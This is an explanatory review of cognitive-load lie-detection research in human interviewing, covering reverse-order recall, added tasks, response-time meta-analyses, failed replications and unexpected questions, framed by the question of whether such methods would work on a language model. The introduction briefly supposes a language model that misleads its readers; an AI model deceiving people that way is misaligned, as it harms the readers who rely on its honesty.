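# Interviewing That Makes Lying Harder, and Whether It Would Work on a Machine

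## Why interviewers try to make lying harder

Lie detection means trying to tell whether a person believes what they are saying. Police officers and asylum interviewers mostly do this by listening and forming an opinion. People who wanted a better method have usually looked for signs of fear. *Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) mentions a Chinese test from about 1000 BC in which suspects had to chew dried rice and spit it out, on the theory that fear dries the mouth. The polygraph, which records pulse, blood pressure, breathing and skin conductivity, is based on the same idea and has the same main defect, which is that innocent people under suspicion feel fear too.

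Since the mid-2000s, some psychologists have started from a different premise, that lying takes mental work. The cognitive approach is a family of interview methods meant to widen the mental difference between lying and telling the truth. An interviewer may ask for a story in reverse order, pose an unexpected question, or withhold evidence until the suspect has given an account. Whether these methods would work on a language model, a program that produces text and can mislead its readers, depends on what they exploit in people.

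### Faint signs

Unaided people are poor at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to sort lies from truths in real time without training or equipment. The judges classified 54% of all statements correctly (total accuracy), but they leaned toward belief. They recognised 61% of truths (truth accuracy) and 47% of lies (lie accuracy). Among 100 people, half of them lying, a judge with these averages would accuse 43, and nearly 20 of those would be honest.

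A lean in the other direction can look like skill. Someone who calls 70% of all statements lies, at random, will have a lie accuracy of 70% and no ability whatever. Researchers therefore often use d′ ("d prime"), a measure of how well a judge tells two groups apart, free of any bias toward one answer:

d′ = z(share of lies called lies) − z(share of truths called lies)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The random accuser scores z(0.70) − z(0.70) = 0, which is chance. Bond and DePaulo's averages give z(0.47) − z(0.39), or about 0.2. An unbiased judge would need to get 69% of statements right to reach a d′ of 1, and 84% to reach 2. (Bond and DePaulo also report an effect size of roughly 0.40, which looks better because it sets average accuracy against the differences between one judge and another.)

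Accuracy might be low because people watch for the wrong things, or because there is little to watch for. A cue is any observable feature of speech or behaviour that differs between lies and truths. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested the two explanations with a lens model, which compares how strongly each behaviour correlates with judges' suspicion and with actual lying. Across 66 behaviours in 153 samples, judges suspected people who came across as incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact, which people tend to cite when they explain how they spot liars, had little to do with their judgments (−0.15). The behaviours that aroused suspicion were largely the ones that accompanied lying, with a correlation between the two sets of 0.59 in one analysis and 0.72 in another. Judges mostly rely on the right cues, but those cues are weak.

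Researchers disagree about how weak the cues to lying are. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) reviewed research on 158 possible cues and found most of them unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, suspect that even this overstates the link. They point to later simulations in which a slight preference for publishing positive results would produce the existing literature even if liars gave off no usable signs. They also cite an upper limit of 70% on the accuracy a judge could reach by combining the known cues.

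Hartwig and Bond conclude that increasing the differences between liars and truth-tellers improves lie detection more readily than teaching lie-catchers which cues are valid. Vrij and colleagues took the same line in *Outsmarting the Liars* (2011), where they said interviewers should ask questions that elicit and amplify cues. To do that, an interviewer needs some idea of what a liar's mind does that an honest person's does not.

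### What a lie costs

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds during a task, such as the digits of a phone number they are about to dial. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory and attention. Because both are limited, two demanding tasks done at once interfere with each other.

*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) divides giving a false answer into three stages, which are activation, decision and construction. Walczyk's 2014 version of the theory adds delivering the lie as a fourth stage. Suppose a detective asks a man where he was on Friday evening, when he was stealing copper from a warehouse.

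The first step is activation, in which the question brings the warehouse to the thief's mind, usually automatically, before he does anything about it. In experiments by Walczyk's group, participants who answered falsely reported that the true answer came to mind by itself and interfered. They had most trouble when lying about truths they had practised, a conflict like the one in the Stroop test, where people struggle to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Duran and colleagues observed a similar conflict in 2010 by tracking people's arms as they moved a Nintendo Wii controller toward one of the possible answers. When participants were about to lie, their movements initially strayed further toward the true answer. The thief has to keep the truth in mind so that he can avoid it, and he also has to keep himself from saying it. Suchotzki and colleagues find the research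 inconclusive on whether this takes active suppression or whether the truth simply competes with the lie and loses.

A liar also has to decide to lie, and Walczyk's group found that having to decide adds to the load. But the results in *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) complicate this a little. Participants saw a coloured square and either named its colour or claimed it was a different one. The time gap between lies and truths was smaller when participants chose whether to lie than when the experimenters told them to. Perhaps having a choice slows honest answers too, because telling the truth then also requires a decision.

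A lying suspect then needs a story. If he says he was at home, the detective may ask who was with him. His story must hang together, fit what the detective knows or might find out, and have enough detail to sound like a memory. Williams and colleagues isolated a small part of this difficulty: the gap between lies and truths grew when a question allowed two or three possible lies instead of one. A real interview allows far more. According to Sporer and Schwandt's working-memory model of deception, as summarised by Walczyk and colleagues, lying is easier for someone who can adapt a real memory or a familiar routine. A liar who has neither must invent the story, which leaves less capacity for speaking.

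Telling the lie also takes effort. The man monitors his face and voice, which an honest person who expects to be believed has less reason to do, and he watches the detective for signs of doubt. He has to remember both the true and false versions of Friday, and if the detective returns to the subject in an hour, he must repeat the false one with the same details.

Preparation makes nearly all of this easier. In Walczyk's account, a person telling a rehearsed lie remembers to lie instead of deciding to, and recalls the story instead of constructing it, with small adjustments to suit the occasion. Both take less effort than inventing a lie on the spot. A thief who works out his alibi before the detective arrives has already done most of the mental work.

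### The evidence from response times

If these steps take effort, they should take time. The cleanest evidence comes from computer tasks in which the same person lies on some trials and tells the truth on others. In the Sheffield lie test, for instance, participants lie or tell the truth depending on the colour of the question. Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 such studies, with 3,307 participants in total, and found that lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer. The standardised effect was 1.26, or 1.05 after a correction for missing, probably unpublished, studies. Psychologists conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

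Suchotzki and colleagues calculated that number by dividing the average gap in response time between lies and truths by the standard deviation of the gap, but people differ far more in overall speed than in how much lying slows them down. When a study did not report the correlation between people's lying and truthful times, they mostly assumed it was 0.88. At that value, and if lies and truths are equally variable, the corrected effect shrinks to about 0.5 when measured against ordinary differences in speed between people. A slow answer is therefore much less informative about a stranger than about someone whose honest answers the tester has already timed.

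The effect was robust in direction. None of the 114 studies found truths significantly slower than lies, though Suchotzki and colleagues had dropped one that did, because its design tied truthful answers to a rare response and lies to a common one. It varied a good deal in size:

- The type of test made a difference. The effect was smallest (0.82) in the autobiographical implicit association test, in which people sort statements about themselves and statements that are plainly true or false using shared response keys.
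- Instructions to lie as convincingly as possible reduced it. Motivated liars may concentrate better, or they may try harder to fake an honest pattern.
- In concealed information tests, where participants deny recognising a detail that they do in fact know, important details produced an effect of 1.60 and trivial ones 0.74. This is roughly what one would expect if a well-rooted truth is harder to keep down.
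- The pace of the questions and their number made no reliable difference, and the effect of telling people to hurry fell just short of significance.

The effect shrank most when participants deliberately resisted the test. In 17 further studies, participants learned how the test worked or how to beat it, for example by slowing down their honest answers, and the effect fell to 0.13, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

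Interviews also differ greatly from keyboard tests. Two earlier meta-analyses of response times in interviews found that lying had effects of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small effects to poor measurement, since many of the studies used stopwatches, asked few questions and let people answer in their own time. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but detectives work under the same conditions. Preparation may matter too. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* (2012) reports a large delay before spoken lies and offers the speakers' short preparation time as a possible reason. Mental effort may not be the only cause of the delay. Emotional words slow people down in simple colour-naming tasks, and lying may be more arousing than telling the truth even when the topic is neutral.

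### Cheap lies and costly truths

Even if the theory is right, some lies should take very little extra mental effort. A thief who really did go to the cinema, but on Thursday, can describe that evening in full and change only the day. Walczyk and colleagues concede that the load of telling such a story may be close to the load of telling the truth, and it is an obvious choice for a clever perpetrator. A liar who leaves out one part of what happened doesn't have to make anything up. Omission can still take effort, though. In four studies that Walczyk and colleagues review, Lane and Wegner found that people who keep a secret try not to think about it, and that trying makes the secret intrude more on their thoughts. Everyday lies, which people tell without much worry about getting caught, probably require little of this extra effort.

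Telling the truth can also take effort. Walczyk's group found that college students took longer to recall their real scores on standardised tests than to lie about them. Answering honestly is hard when the memory is old, the answer needs qualification to make sense, or the question calls for an opinion the person has never formed. An innocent suspect who badly wants the detective to believe him may be working as hard as a guilty one.

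In 2014, McCornack and colleagues objected more generally that the usual models overestimate how much mental work lying takes. Burgoon replied in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* (2015) that their objection was too sweeping, and proposed thirteen conditions that raise or lower the effort, including the demands on the speaker's memory, the form of the lie, the expected length of the answer, how recent the events are and how much the speaker has prepared. In research on temptation, people who can gain money by lying do so more often when they are tired or short of time, which suggests that for some of them honesty takes more thought than lying. Suchotzki and colleagues argue that this need not contradict the response-time studies, because the temptation studies test whether people will lie, while the response-time studies measure how much effort lying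 takes once they have decided to.

### Measuring load and imposing it

An interviewer can look for the signs of cognitive load that lying produces by itself, as Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal proposed in 1981, but those signs are faint. Vrij, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *A cognitive load approach to lie detection*, call this measuring cognitive load. They propose imposing cognitive load instead, which means adding a demanding task or instruction to the interview in the hope that liars cope worse than truth-tellers. A liar, they reason, has already used more of a limited mental capacity and has less left for the extra task. They report that observers tell lies from truths better when interviewers make such demands.

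Some invented numbers show how the argument works. If everyone has a mental capacity of 10, telling the truth uses 4, lying uses 7, and an added task uses 5, then the truth-teller needs 9 and copes, while the liar needs 12 and starts to make mistakes. If the added task uses only 2, both cope, and if it uses 7, both fail, so the interviewer learns nothing in either case. If the liar has rehearsed and the lie also uses only 4, no added task will separate the two. The method therefore works only if lying is harder than telling the truth, the task is the right difficulty for people whose capacity the interviewer does not know, and overload shows in speech or behaviour. Walczyk and colleagues raise the concern that in a serious police interview, guilty and innocent suspects may already be under so much load that adding more does not distinguish them well.

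Interviewers can add cognitive load in two ways. Intrinsic load comes from the lying itself, and an interviewer raises it by asking about the events in a way the liar did not foresee. Extraneous load comes from outside the lie, as when a suspect has to do arithmetic or hold the interviewer's gaze while answering.

Extra mental load has not widened the gap between truths and lies in response-time experiments, contrary to what Vrij and colleagues' argument predicts. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) pooled 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, with 792 participants. Truths were consistently faster than lies, but load did not increase the difference. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2020) reports that high load made true and false answers more alike. In *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive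 Load*, Brennan and Hutchison (2026) found that people's ability to control their attention was related to how long their lies took, but the added load was not related to anything they measured. These experiments mostly used short answers on a computer, and long interviews might give different results. But response times show the effort of lying most clearly, so the predicted effect should have been easiest to find there.

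### Seven justifications

Neequaye (2022), in *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, argues that the cognitive load hypothesis has not been severely tested, meaning that it has not faced tests it would probably fail if it were false. He traced how 24 publications got from theory to prediction and found that they drew on the same set of justifications, but in no systematic way. A critic who wants to design a severe test therefore has no agreed justification to test, and ambiguities in the justifications make it hard to say what a severe test would be.

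A second review, *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (Neequaye, 2023), examines seven of these justifications and calls their theoretical fitness "variable and unknown". One of them is that liars must suppress the truth, a handicap that an interviewer can exploit. An earlier version, *A Critical Review of Cognitive Load Lie detection*, was blunter and found significant limitations in every justification.

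Suppose an experiment finds that liars handle the added task as well as truth-tellers do. A defender of the claim about suppression can say that the task was too light, or so heavy that it overwhelmed everyone, or that the participants had rehearsed, or that the truth was too trivial to need suppressing. Each excuse is plausible, and several come from Walczyk and colleagues' own list of factors. Unless the researchers specify beforehand how strong the truth must be and how heavy the task, no such result will count against the claim. Neequaye's complaint does not depend on lying being easy. He proposes research questions whose answers would make the justifications more precise.

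The method's originators don't seem to have replied directly to Neequaye, but they have since given ground to other critics. In *From imposing cognitive load to exploiting different strategies*, Vrij and Leal (2023) respond to Brimbal and colleagues, who had failed to replicate their findings on reverse-order recall. They write that they still believe in the principle of imposing load but have had difficulty turning it into a useful technique, and they do not recommend the techniques they tried. Their current rationale is that honest people want to tell everything and liars want to keep their stories simple, so an interviewer should encourage people to say more and see who can. This gives up a good part of what made the original idea attractive, but it relies less on the claim that lying is mentally exhausting. It may also be easier to test, since it predicts that truth-tellers will provide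 more new information.

Vrij and Leal give three reasons why liars keep their stories simple. A short story is easier to tell, is easier to repeat consistently in a later interview, and avoids giving away incriminating material. Each reason reflects a separate weakness that an interviewer can target.

Imposed load is meant to strain a liar's limited working memory. The best-known example is reverse-order recall, which asks a person to recount events from last to first. Unexpected questions target limited preparation, since a truth-teller can answer them from memory but a liar is unlikely to have prepared for them. The strategic use of evidence targets the liar's ignorance of what the interviewer knows. The interviewer withholds his evidence until the suspect has given an account, then checks the account against it, hoping to find a contradiction between the two, called a statement-evidence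 inconsistency.

A liar may have one of these weaknesses without the others. A thief who has rehearsed his alibi will probably cope with an added task but is likely to struggle if asked who sat next to him in the cinema. Even with a perfect memory and a month to prepare, he will still deny having been near the warehouse if nobody has told him about the camera over the door.

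## Recalling events in reverse order and other added tasks

A thief who has rehearsed a false alibi about an evening at the cinema has probably rehearsed it in chronological order. He buys a ticket, finds his seat, watches the film and takes the bus home, and each step reminds him of the next. If the detective asks him to start with the bus and work back to the ticket, he loses that help. He has to hold the story in mind, find the step before the one he has just described, and check that it fits what he has already said. A man who really went to the cinema can, in principle, recall the evening starting from any point.

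*Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007) gives two reasons why reverse-order recall is hard for anyone. People store events in the order in which they happen, and working backwards makes it harder to fill in a story from general knowledge of how such events usually go. The paper cites a 1970 experiment in which people did worse at a manual task if they had to recall a list backwards at the same time. The extra demand should affect liars more, because they are already busy lying. But it also makes recall harder for honest people, since they remember events in forward order too.

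Some police interviewers already asked witnesses to recall events in reverse order. The request is part of the cognitive interview, a set of methods for helping cooperative witnesses remember, because a change of perspective can bring back details that the first telling missed. So it could increase the differences between liars and truth-tellers in two ways, by making liars stumble or by helping honest people remember more.

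A secondary task, such as holding eye contact or remembering a pattern of dots, lets a liar tell his story in the order he practised, so it can only hurt him by using up working memory. Recalling events in reverse order also undoes some of his preparation. If reverse-order recall made lies easier to detect and an equally hard secondary task did not, that would suggest that the liar's main weakness is what he has failed to prepare.

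### The missing ten pounds

Vrij and colleagues recruited 80 undergraduates and staged an event for half of them. Each of the 40 truth-tellers played Connect 4, a board game, with another student who was secretly working for the experimenters. One stranger came in to wipe the blackboard. Another came looking for a wallet, found it, and claimed that a £10 note was missing. The 40 liars instead took the £10, hid it on their person, and had to claim that they had been playing the game. The experimenters gave them a written summary of the game and the interruptions so they could describe events they had not experienced.

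A uniformed police officer who did not know which students were lying then asked each of them a single question. Half of each group had to report everything that had happened in as much detail as possible, and the other half had to do so in reverse order. The experimenters promised £10 to students who convinced the officer and said the rest would have to write a statement, but everyone got the money. Coders measured 16 features of the students' speech and behaviour. Only one feature separated liars from truth-tellers when they recalled events in chronological order, compared with eight in reverse order. The table gives the averages for all nine.

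| Feature | Chronological, honest | Chronological, lying | Reverse, honest | Reverse, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of things heard | 6.3 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Details of place and time | 17.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| Words per minute | 163 | 169 | 164 | 142 |
| Hesitations per 100 words | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Speech errors per 100 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Remarks about thoughts or reasoning | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
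| Eye blinks per minute | 19.6 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 27.1 |
| Leg and foot movements per minute | 15.0 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| Hand and finger movements per minute | 14.6 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 15.4 |

Much of this fits the theory. Truth-tellers spoke equally fast in either order, but liars who told their story backwards spoke more slowly, hesitated more and gave fewer details of place and time than liars who told it forwards. Part of the difference in how many things people reported hearing comes from the truth-tellers, who reported more in reverse order, as one would expect if going backwards helps people remember.

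Other results fit the theory less well. Vrij and colleagues had predicted that hard thinking would make liars blink and move less, but liars recalling events in reverse order blinked more and moved their legs more. The researchers attributed this to nervousness. They may be right, but after-the-fact explanations like this one make the theory hard to test, as Neequaye complained.

A feature can separate the groups significantly in one order but not the other even when the gap is about the same size in both, so the fair test is whether the gap changed. The change was significant for four features (things heard, speaking speed, hand movements and leg movements) and narrowly missed significance for two more. With 20 students in each group and 16 features to compare, some of these differences are probably noise.

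In a second experiment, Vrij and colleagues tested whether police officers could use the cues. Each of 55 British officers, most of whom rated themselves inexperienced at interviewing, watched 12 interviews, and in half of them the student was lying. The 31 officers who watched reverse-order interviews recognised 56% of truths and 60% of lies, or 58% overall. The 24 who watched chronological interviews recognised 50% of truths and 42% of lies, or 46% overall. Calculated from those averages, d′ is about 0.4 for reverse order and −0.2 for chronological order. The officers also rated how hard each student seemed to be thinking, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated liars higher than truth-tellers in reverse order (4.9 against 3.8) but not in chronological order (3.7 against 4.0).

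Much of the gain of 12 percentage points comes from a control group that did worse than chance. Compared with the 54% that unaided judges usually manage, the gain is four points. Each group of officers also saw only 12 students, so its accuracy depended heavily on which six liars and six truth-tellers it saw. Vrij and colleagues concede that the accuracy was not high, and note that they had made lying easier by telling the liars what the truth-tellers had experienced.

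### Routes and libraries

Describing a route backwards is more natural than describing an evening backwards, since people do it when they give directions home. In *Imposing cognitive load to elicit cues to deceit*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2012) asked 31 professionals to describe a route they had taken, both truthfully and falsely, in forward and reverse order. The researchers could therefore compare each person's lies with the same person's truthful accounts, which removes much of the noise from some people being more talkative or nervous than others. The reverse-order answers contained more prominent cues to deceit.

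Fenn and colleagues tested whether reverse-order interviewing also works on plans, which are what border officers and airport screeners need to ask about. In *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* (2015), they gave 19 students ten minutes to plan an errand in a university library. The truth-tellers planned to find a book and a periodical, while the liars planned to steal them and could use some of the time to invent a cover story. A confederate stopped each student on the way, and an interviewer asked what they had been about to do, in either chronological or reverse order. The researchers then showed videos of all 19 interviews to 145 online observers.

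When the students described their plans in chronological order, the observers correctly judged 47% of truth-tellers and 36% of liars. When the students described them in reverse order, the figures were 37% and 40%. Reverse order made the observers more likely to call anyone a liar, but the increase was larger for truth-tellers than for liars. The observers thought that truth-tellers were thinking harder in reverse order (4.7 on a seven-point scale, against 4.0 in chronological order), and saw a smaller difference in liars (3.9 against 3.6). A second group of observers also thought that reverse order strained the truth-tellers, but noticed no difference in the liars.

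Fenn and colleagues suggest that an honest plan takes effort to describe because the truth-teller has no memory to consult and has to imagine an errand she has never run. A liar can describe a familiar routine instead. One liar described walking through the library to basketball practice, as she did every week, so she could rely on memory when the honest students could not.

Only four truth-tellers in this experiment answered in reverse order, so the result depends on them, however many observers watched. The observers also did worse than chance in every condition, possibly because the honest students in such a small sample happened to look dishonest. The experiment shows that the technique can backfire, but it is weak evidence of how often.

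### The replication

The more serious failure came from a registered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data. Brimbal, Jones and Quinby (2025), in *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?*, repeated and extended the study of routes. They interviewed participants twice about a mission they had completed. Participants lied in one interview and told the truth in the other, and each time they were asked to tell the story in both chronological and reverse order. Truth-tellers gave more detailed and more plausible accounts than liars, but the gap was no wider in reverse order, either on the original study's cues or on others from research on cognitive load.

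Brimbal and colleagues found no statistical interaction between veracity (whether the person was telling the truth) and recall order. The method depends on that interaction, because if liars' accounts are poorer than truth-tellers' by the same margin in both orders, an interviewer gains nothing by asking for the story backwards.

In Brimbal and colleagues' second experiment, judges read two transcripts, as in the original study, or watched two videos. Recall order had some effect on how judges classified truthful accounts when they had to choose between truth and lie, but no effect on their overall accuracy. The researchers recommend more work on the theory before anyone trains practitioners to use the technique.

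Vrij and Leal replied with several explanations, which they call speculative. One is that the effects in the original study were rather weak, so a replication always had a fair chance of failing. But if an effect is too weak to show up reliably in a laboratory, a detective can't rely on it to judge one suspect.

Another explanation is motivation. Vrij and Leal write that their participants cared considerably more about the task than those in the replication did. Telling everything takes effort, and telling it backwards takes more, so an unmotivated honest person will say less and sound more like a liar. Brimbal and colleagues had dismissed this possibility by citing Hartwig and Bond's work on cues to deception. Vrij and Leal answer that that work did not examine how motivation affects people in interviews designed to draw cues out.

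The existing experiments allow a rough test of whether low motivation made honest participants sound like liars. If it had, the replication should have found little difference between truth-tellers and liars, but truth-tellers were more detailed and more plausible. Fenn and colleagues' interviewees rated their own motivation at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and in the experiment with the missing £10, 80% of students gave a rating of 5 or higher. These levels seem similar, yet the technique worked against the honest students in the library experiment.

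Neither point settles the matter, since the library experiment was tiny and was about plans, and tired participants may have given up only on the backward half of the interview. An experiment that varied both the reward and the recall order would be a better test. If Vrij and Leal are right, reverse-order recall might work better with real suspects, who have strong reasons to make an effort.

Vrij and Leal also doubt that the replication's judges were attentive, since they were paid online workers and Brimbal and colleagues did not check that they had followed the material. But inattentive judges can't explain why the first experiment found no wider gap in the interviews themselves. Fenn and colleagues excluded online observers who gave no sensible reason for their judgments, and the technique still failed.

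Vrij and Leal no longer recommend reverse-order recall for overloading liars, but they still use it as a memory aid after the interviewee has told the story. They cite three studies in which truth-tellers then added more new information than liars did. This use is closer to the technique's original purpose in the cognitive interview, and the technique's failure to overload liars is not evidence against using it to aid memory.

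### Eye contact, number plates and pairs of suspects

Researchers have also tried tasks that don't change the order of the story. Vrij and Leal mention experiments in which interviewees had to hold the interviewer's gaze or remember a car's number plate while they told their story. They recommend neither, because the differences were not particularly strong and they don't think such instructions are feasible in a real interview.

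Forced turn-taking, which requires two suspects who claim to have been together, came closest to success. The interviewer lets one of them begin, interrupts, asks the other to continue, and soon switches back. Honest pairs picked up the story fluently. Liars waited longer and were more likely to repeat their partner's last words before going on. Observers who knew to look for these signs classified 76.7% of cases correctly.

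Cognitive load may have little to do with this result. Two people who spent an evening together can each continue the story from any point, while two liars share only what they agreed on beforehand. If they are interrupted at a random moment, they are likely to need details they never agreed on. If so, the technique works mainly because their preparation is limited, and it is no use against a suspect who claims to have been alone.

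### Load and response times

Experiments on response times can test the principle more precisely than interviews can. In the 21 studies that Verschuere and colleagues pooled, the added load was most often a second task, such as remembering a string of letters. Other studies used a deadline, a foreign language, sleep deprivation, stress, or a tiring task beforehand.

Without the load, truths took an average of 1,019 milliseconds and lies took 1,205. With it, truths took 1,054 and lies 1,201. The gap shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147, mostly because truths slowed down. Measured in standard deviations, the gap (Cohen's d) fell from 1.45 to 1.28. When Verschuere and colleagues compared the gaps study by study, the average change was −0.18 (Hedges' g, a similar measure corrected for small samples), which is small but statistically significant.

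The average conceals a good deal of disagreement. Load significantly widened the gap in two studies, narrowed it in eight and made no reliable difference in eleven. The effects ranged from +0.73 to −1.12. Some of this comes from differences between kinds of load:

- The three studies that used a foreign language had an average effect of −0.56, the clearest sign of harm.
- The twelve that added a second task had an average of −0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero.
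- Published studies averaged −0.02 and unpublished ones −0.34, so someone who read only the journals would have seen no effect at all.

Verschuere and colleagues treat these breakdowns as exploratory. The safest reading is that an ordinary secondary task leaves the gap about the same size.

They explain this by analogy with traffic, where a fast car beats a slow one on an open road but both go at the same speed in a jam. Mental load may likewise burden working memory so much that truthful answers are no longer faster than lies. They add that load may even help some liars by letting them focus on the second task instead of dwelling on their deceptive answers. Mental arithmetic is already an established way to beat a polygraph, so an interviewer who gives a suspect sums to do may be helping him lie.

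These results count against the claim that extra load burdens liars more than truth-tellers, though not against the idea that lying takes effort. The tasks can't have been too light, because they slowed truthful answers. A better defence of the claim is that liars' difficulties may appear in the second task instead of in their answers. Verschuere and colleagues accept this possibility and cite an experiment by Hu and colleagues as an example, although load sharply narrowed the gap in response times in that experiment.

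How far this applies to interviews is debatable. A participant who only presses a key or gives a brief answer does not have to build a story, remember it or watch a detective for signs of doubt, so he does little of the work that an added task would compete with. The strain can show only in how fast he responds, whereas a struggling liar in an interview can say less.

Recalling events in reverse order made the liars in the missing £10 experiment less fluent and left the truth-tellers about as fluent as before, much as the theory predicts. But that was one experiment with 80 people. The honest students in the library, who seemed to struggle more than the liars, look more like the participants in the response-time studies.

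### Who is vulnerable to load?

If added tasks work by exhausting working memory, they should work best on people who have the least of it. Maldonado, Marchak and colleagues tested this directly in *The Role of Working Memory Capacity and Cognitive Load in Producing Lies* (2018). Students first answered 64 questions about themselves truthfully, then took two tests of working memory. In both tests they had to remember letters, while judging whether sums were correct in one and whether sentences made sense in the other.

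Next, each student memorised the positions of four dots in a grid, answered eight of the questions (four of them falsely), and then filled in the dots from memory. The dots formed a straight line in the easy version and were scattered in the hard one. In one experiment, 64 students took turns questioning each other through an experimenter and judging each other face to face. In another, 57 students answered on camera and three volunteers judged the recordings.

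The hard pattern did not make lies easier to detect overall, but it did for students who scored poorly on the sentence test. Maldonado and colleagues divide d′ by the square root of 2. Without that division, d′ for these students rose from about 0.5 with the easy pattern to 1.1 with the hard one. For an unbiased judge, that is an increase from roughly 60% correct to 71%. Students who scored well on the test were no easier to catch with the hard pattern.

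This is the best evidence that working memory matters to a liar under load, but it is fragile. The test with sums showed no such relationship, and Maldonado and colleagues had not predicted that the two tests would differ. In the face-to-face experiment, how detectable a student was on half of the questions barely predicted how detectable they were on the other half. Because the measure is so unreliable, any pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

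Students also made mistakes when they were supposed to tell the truth. About 14% of these answers did not match what the student had written earlier, while only 6% of the supposed lies matched. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, since a truth had to repeat the original answer and almost anything else counted as a lie. But mistaken truths were more common among students with low scores on the sentence test. Maldonado and colleagues worry that an interrogator who questions such people repeatedly will mistake their forgetting for deceit. The harder load does not explain the errors, as students made slightly fewer under it (9%, against 11% with the easy pattern). A detective who uses an added task would therefore mainly catch liars with poor working memory, and among honest people, those with poor working memory are already the most likely to contradict themselves.

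Brennan and Hutchison (2025), in *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, used a similar procedure and also timed the answers. In their first experiment, with 75 students, lies took 181 milliseconds longer than truths under the light load and 353 milliseconds longer under the heavy one. The cognitive approach predicts this wider gap, but it came from truthful answers, which were faster under the heavy load (941 milliseconds against 1,085), while lies took nearly the same time under both loads (1,266 and 1,294). The theory doesn't explain why a harder task would speed up honest people.

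The effect disappeared in Brennan and Hutchison's second experiment, which tested 155 students. A computer revealed the questions a few words at a time so that nobody could prepare an answer early. The gap was 455 milliseconds under the light load and 436 under the heavy one. The heavier load was harder, since students remembered fewer of the dots, but Brennan and Hutchison say the conflicting results make them doubt that their manipulation was valid.

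They also asked research assistants to watch the recordings and guess which answers were lies. Students who were slow to lie were easier to judge correctly, and students who were slow to tell the truth were harder. Both relationships held under either load in the second experiment, but only under the heavy load in the first. They were modest, with response times accounting for 5% to 9% of the differences in how well the assistants judged each student. Still, slow honest answers led the assistants to make more false accusations.

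Brennan and Hutchison describe a 1978 experiment in which Kraut inserted a pause of either one or seven seconds into a recording of someone answering a question about marijuana. After the long pause, listeners were more likely to think a denial was a lie but more likely to believe an admission. Innocent suspects nearly always deny the accusation, so an added task would hurt them most if it slowed their answers.

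## Questions the liar did not expect

An unexpected question should burden mainly the liar, whereas an added task burdens everyone who has to answer. Suppose the thief has spent an afternoon on his cinema alibi. He has learned the film's plot, when it started and which bus runs past the cinema, because he would ask about those things if he were the detective. Then the detective asks where the exit was in relation to the thief's seat. A man who sat there on Friday can probably picture the room, while the thief can invent an answer, guess from other cinemas he knows, or say he doesn't remember.

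CREST, a British research centre on security threats, explains in its guide for investigators that liars prepare answers to the questions they expect. Planned lies usually contain fewer verbal cues to deception than spontaneous ones, but planning helps only if liars foresee the right questions. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, describe an argument by Clemens and colleagues that liars typically rehearse what they will claim they intended to do, but forget to rehearse how they supposedly planned it.

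### Surprising but answerable

It is easy to surprise a liar, but the question must also be one that a truth-teller can answer. Few people with a false story about a restaurant will have decided how many lamps hung from the ceiling, but honest diners seldom count lamps either. Both would guess or give up, and the interviewer would learn nothing. Vrij and colleagues recommend asking about central topics, where "I don't remember" sounds odd. Few people forget whether they sat by the door, for example.

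Researchers have mostly used four kinds of question:

- Some are about layout, such as where two friends sat in relation to the front door, or where the nearest other diners were. A question about the wall behind them would be worse, since they had their backs to it.
- Others are about order and timing. An interviewer can ask in which order the friends discussed the topics they have mentioned. Asking how long the food took to arrive seems weaker, because honest people easily misjudge a wait.
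- Questions about planning ask how someone prepared for an event or what they changed along the way. They suit only people who did some planning. A man who went to the cinema on impulse has nothing to report.
- The interviewer can also ask for a drawing. A suspect can say he sat "near the window" and leave it there, but a sketch has to put the door, the counter and the tables somewhere.

CREST's *The Unexpected Questions Technique* mentions a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes but less about the process that led to them. The liars had apparently put their effort into the part of the story they thought mattered.

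### Two people, one lunch

Vrij and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of people in a 2009 paper also called *Outsmarting the Liars*. Truthful pairs had eaten lunch together in a restaurant, and lying pairs had to pretend they had. The interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with opening questions that anyone would expect. The interviewer then asked about space and time, and asked each person to draw the layout of the restaurant.

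Lying pairs contradicted each other more than honest pairs did, but only on the unexpected questions. They had prepared well enough for the opening ones. The blog of the law firm Bennett & Bennett (2009), which quotes the paper at length, adds that the only earlier study of such pairs had found liars more consistent with each other than truth-tellers. Detectives who treat agreement between two suspects as a sign of honesty may therefore be misled by rehearsed answers.

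Some invented numbers show why separate questioning is hard for liars. Suppose the interviewer asks which quarter of the restaurant the friends sat in. Two liars who never discussed it and guess at random will agree one time in four. If honest diners each remember correctly nine times in ten, they will agree about 81% of the time. Over four such questions, the liars should match on about one and the honest pair on about three. The liars' answers can each be plausible and still not match, because it is too late for them to confer. The honest pair don't need to confer because they remember the same room.

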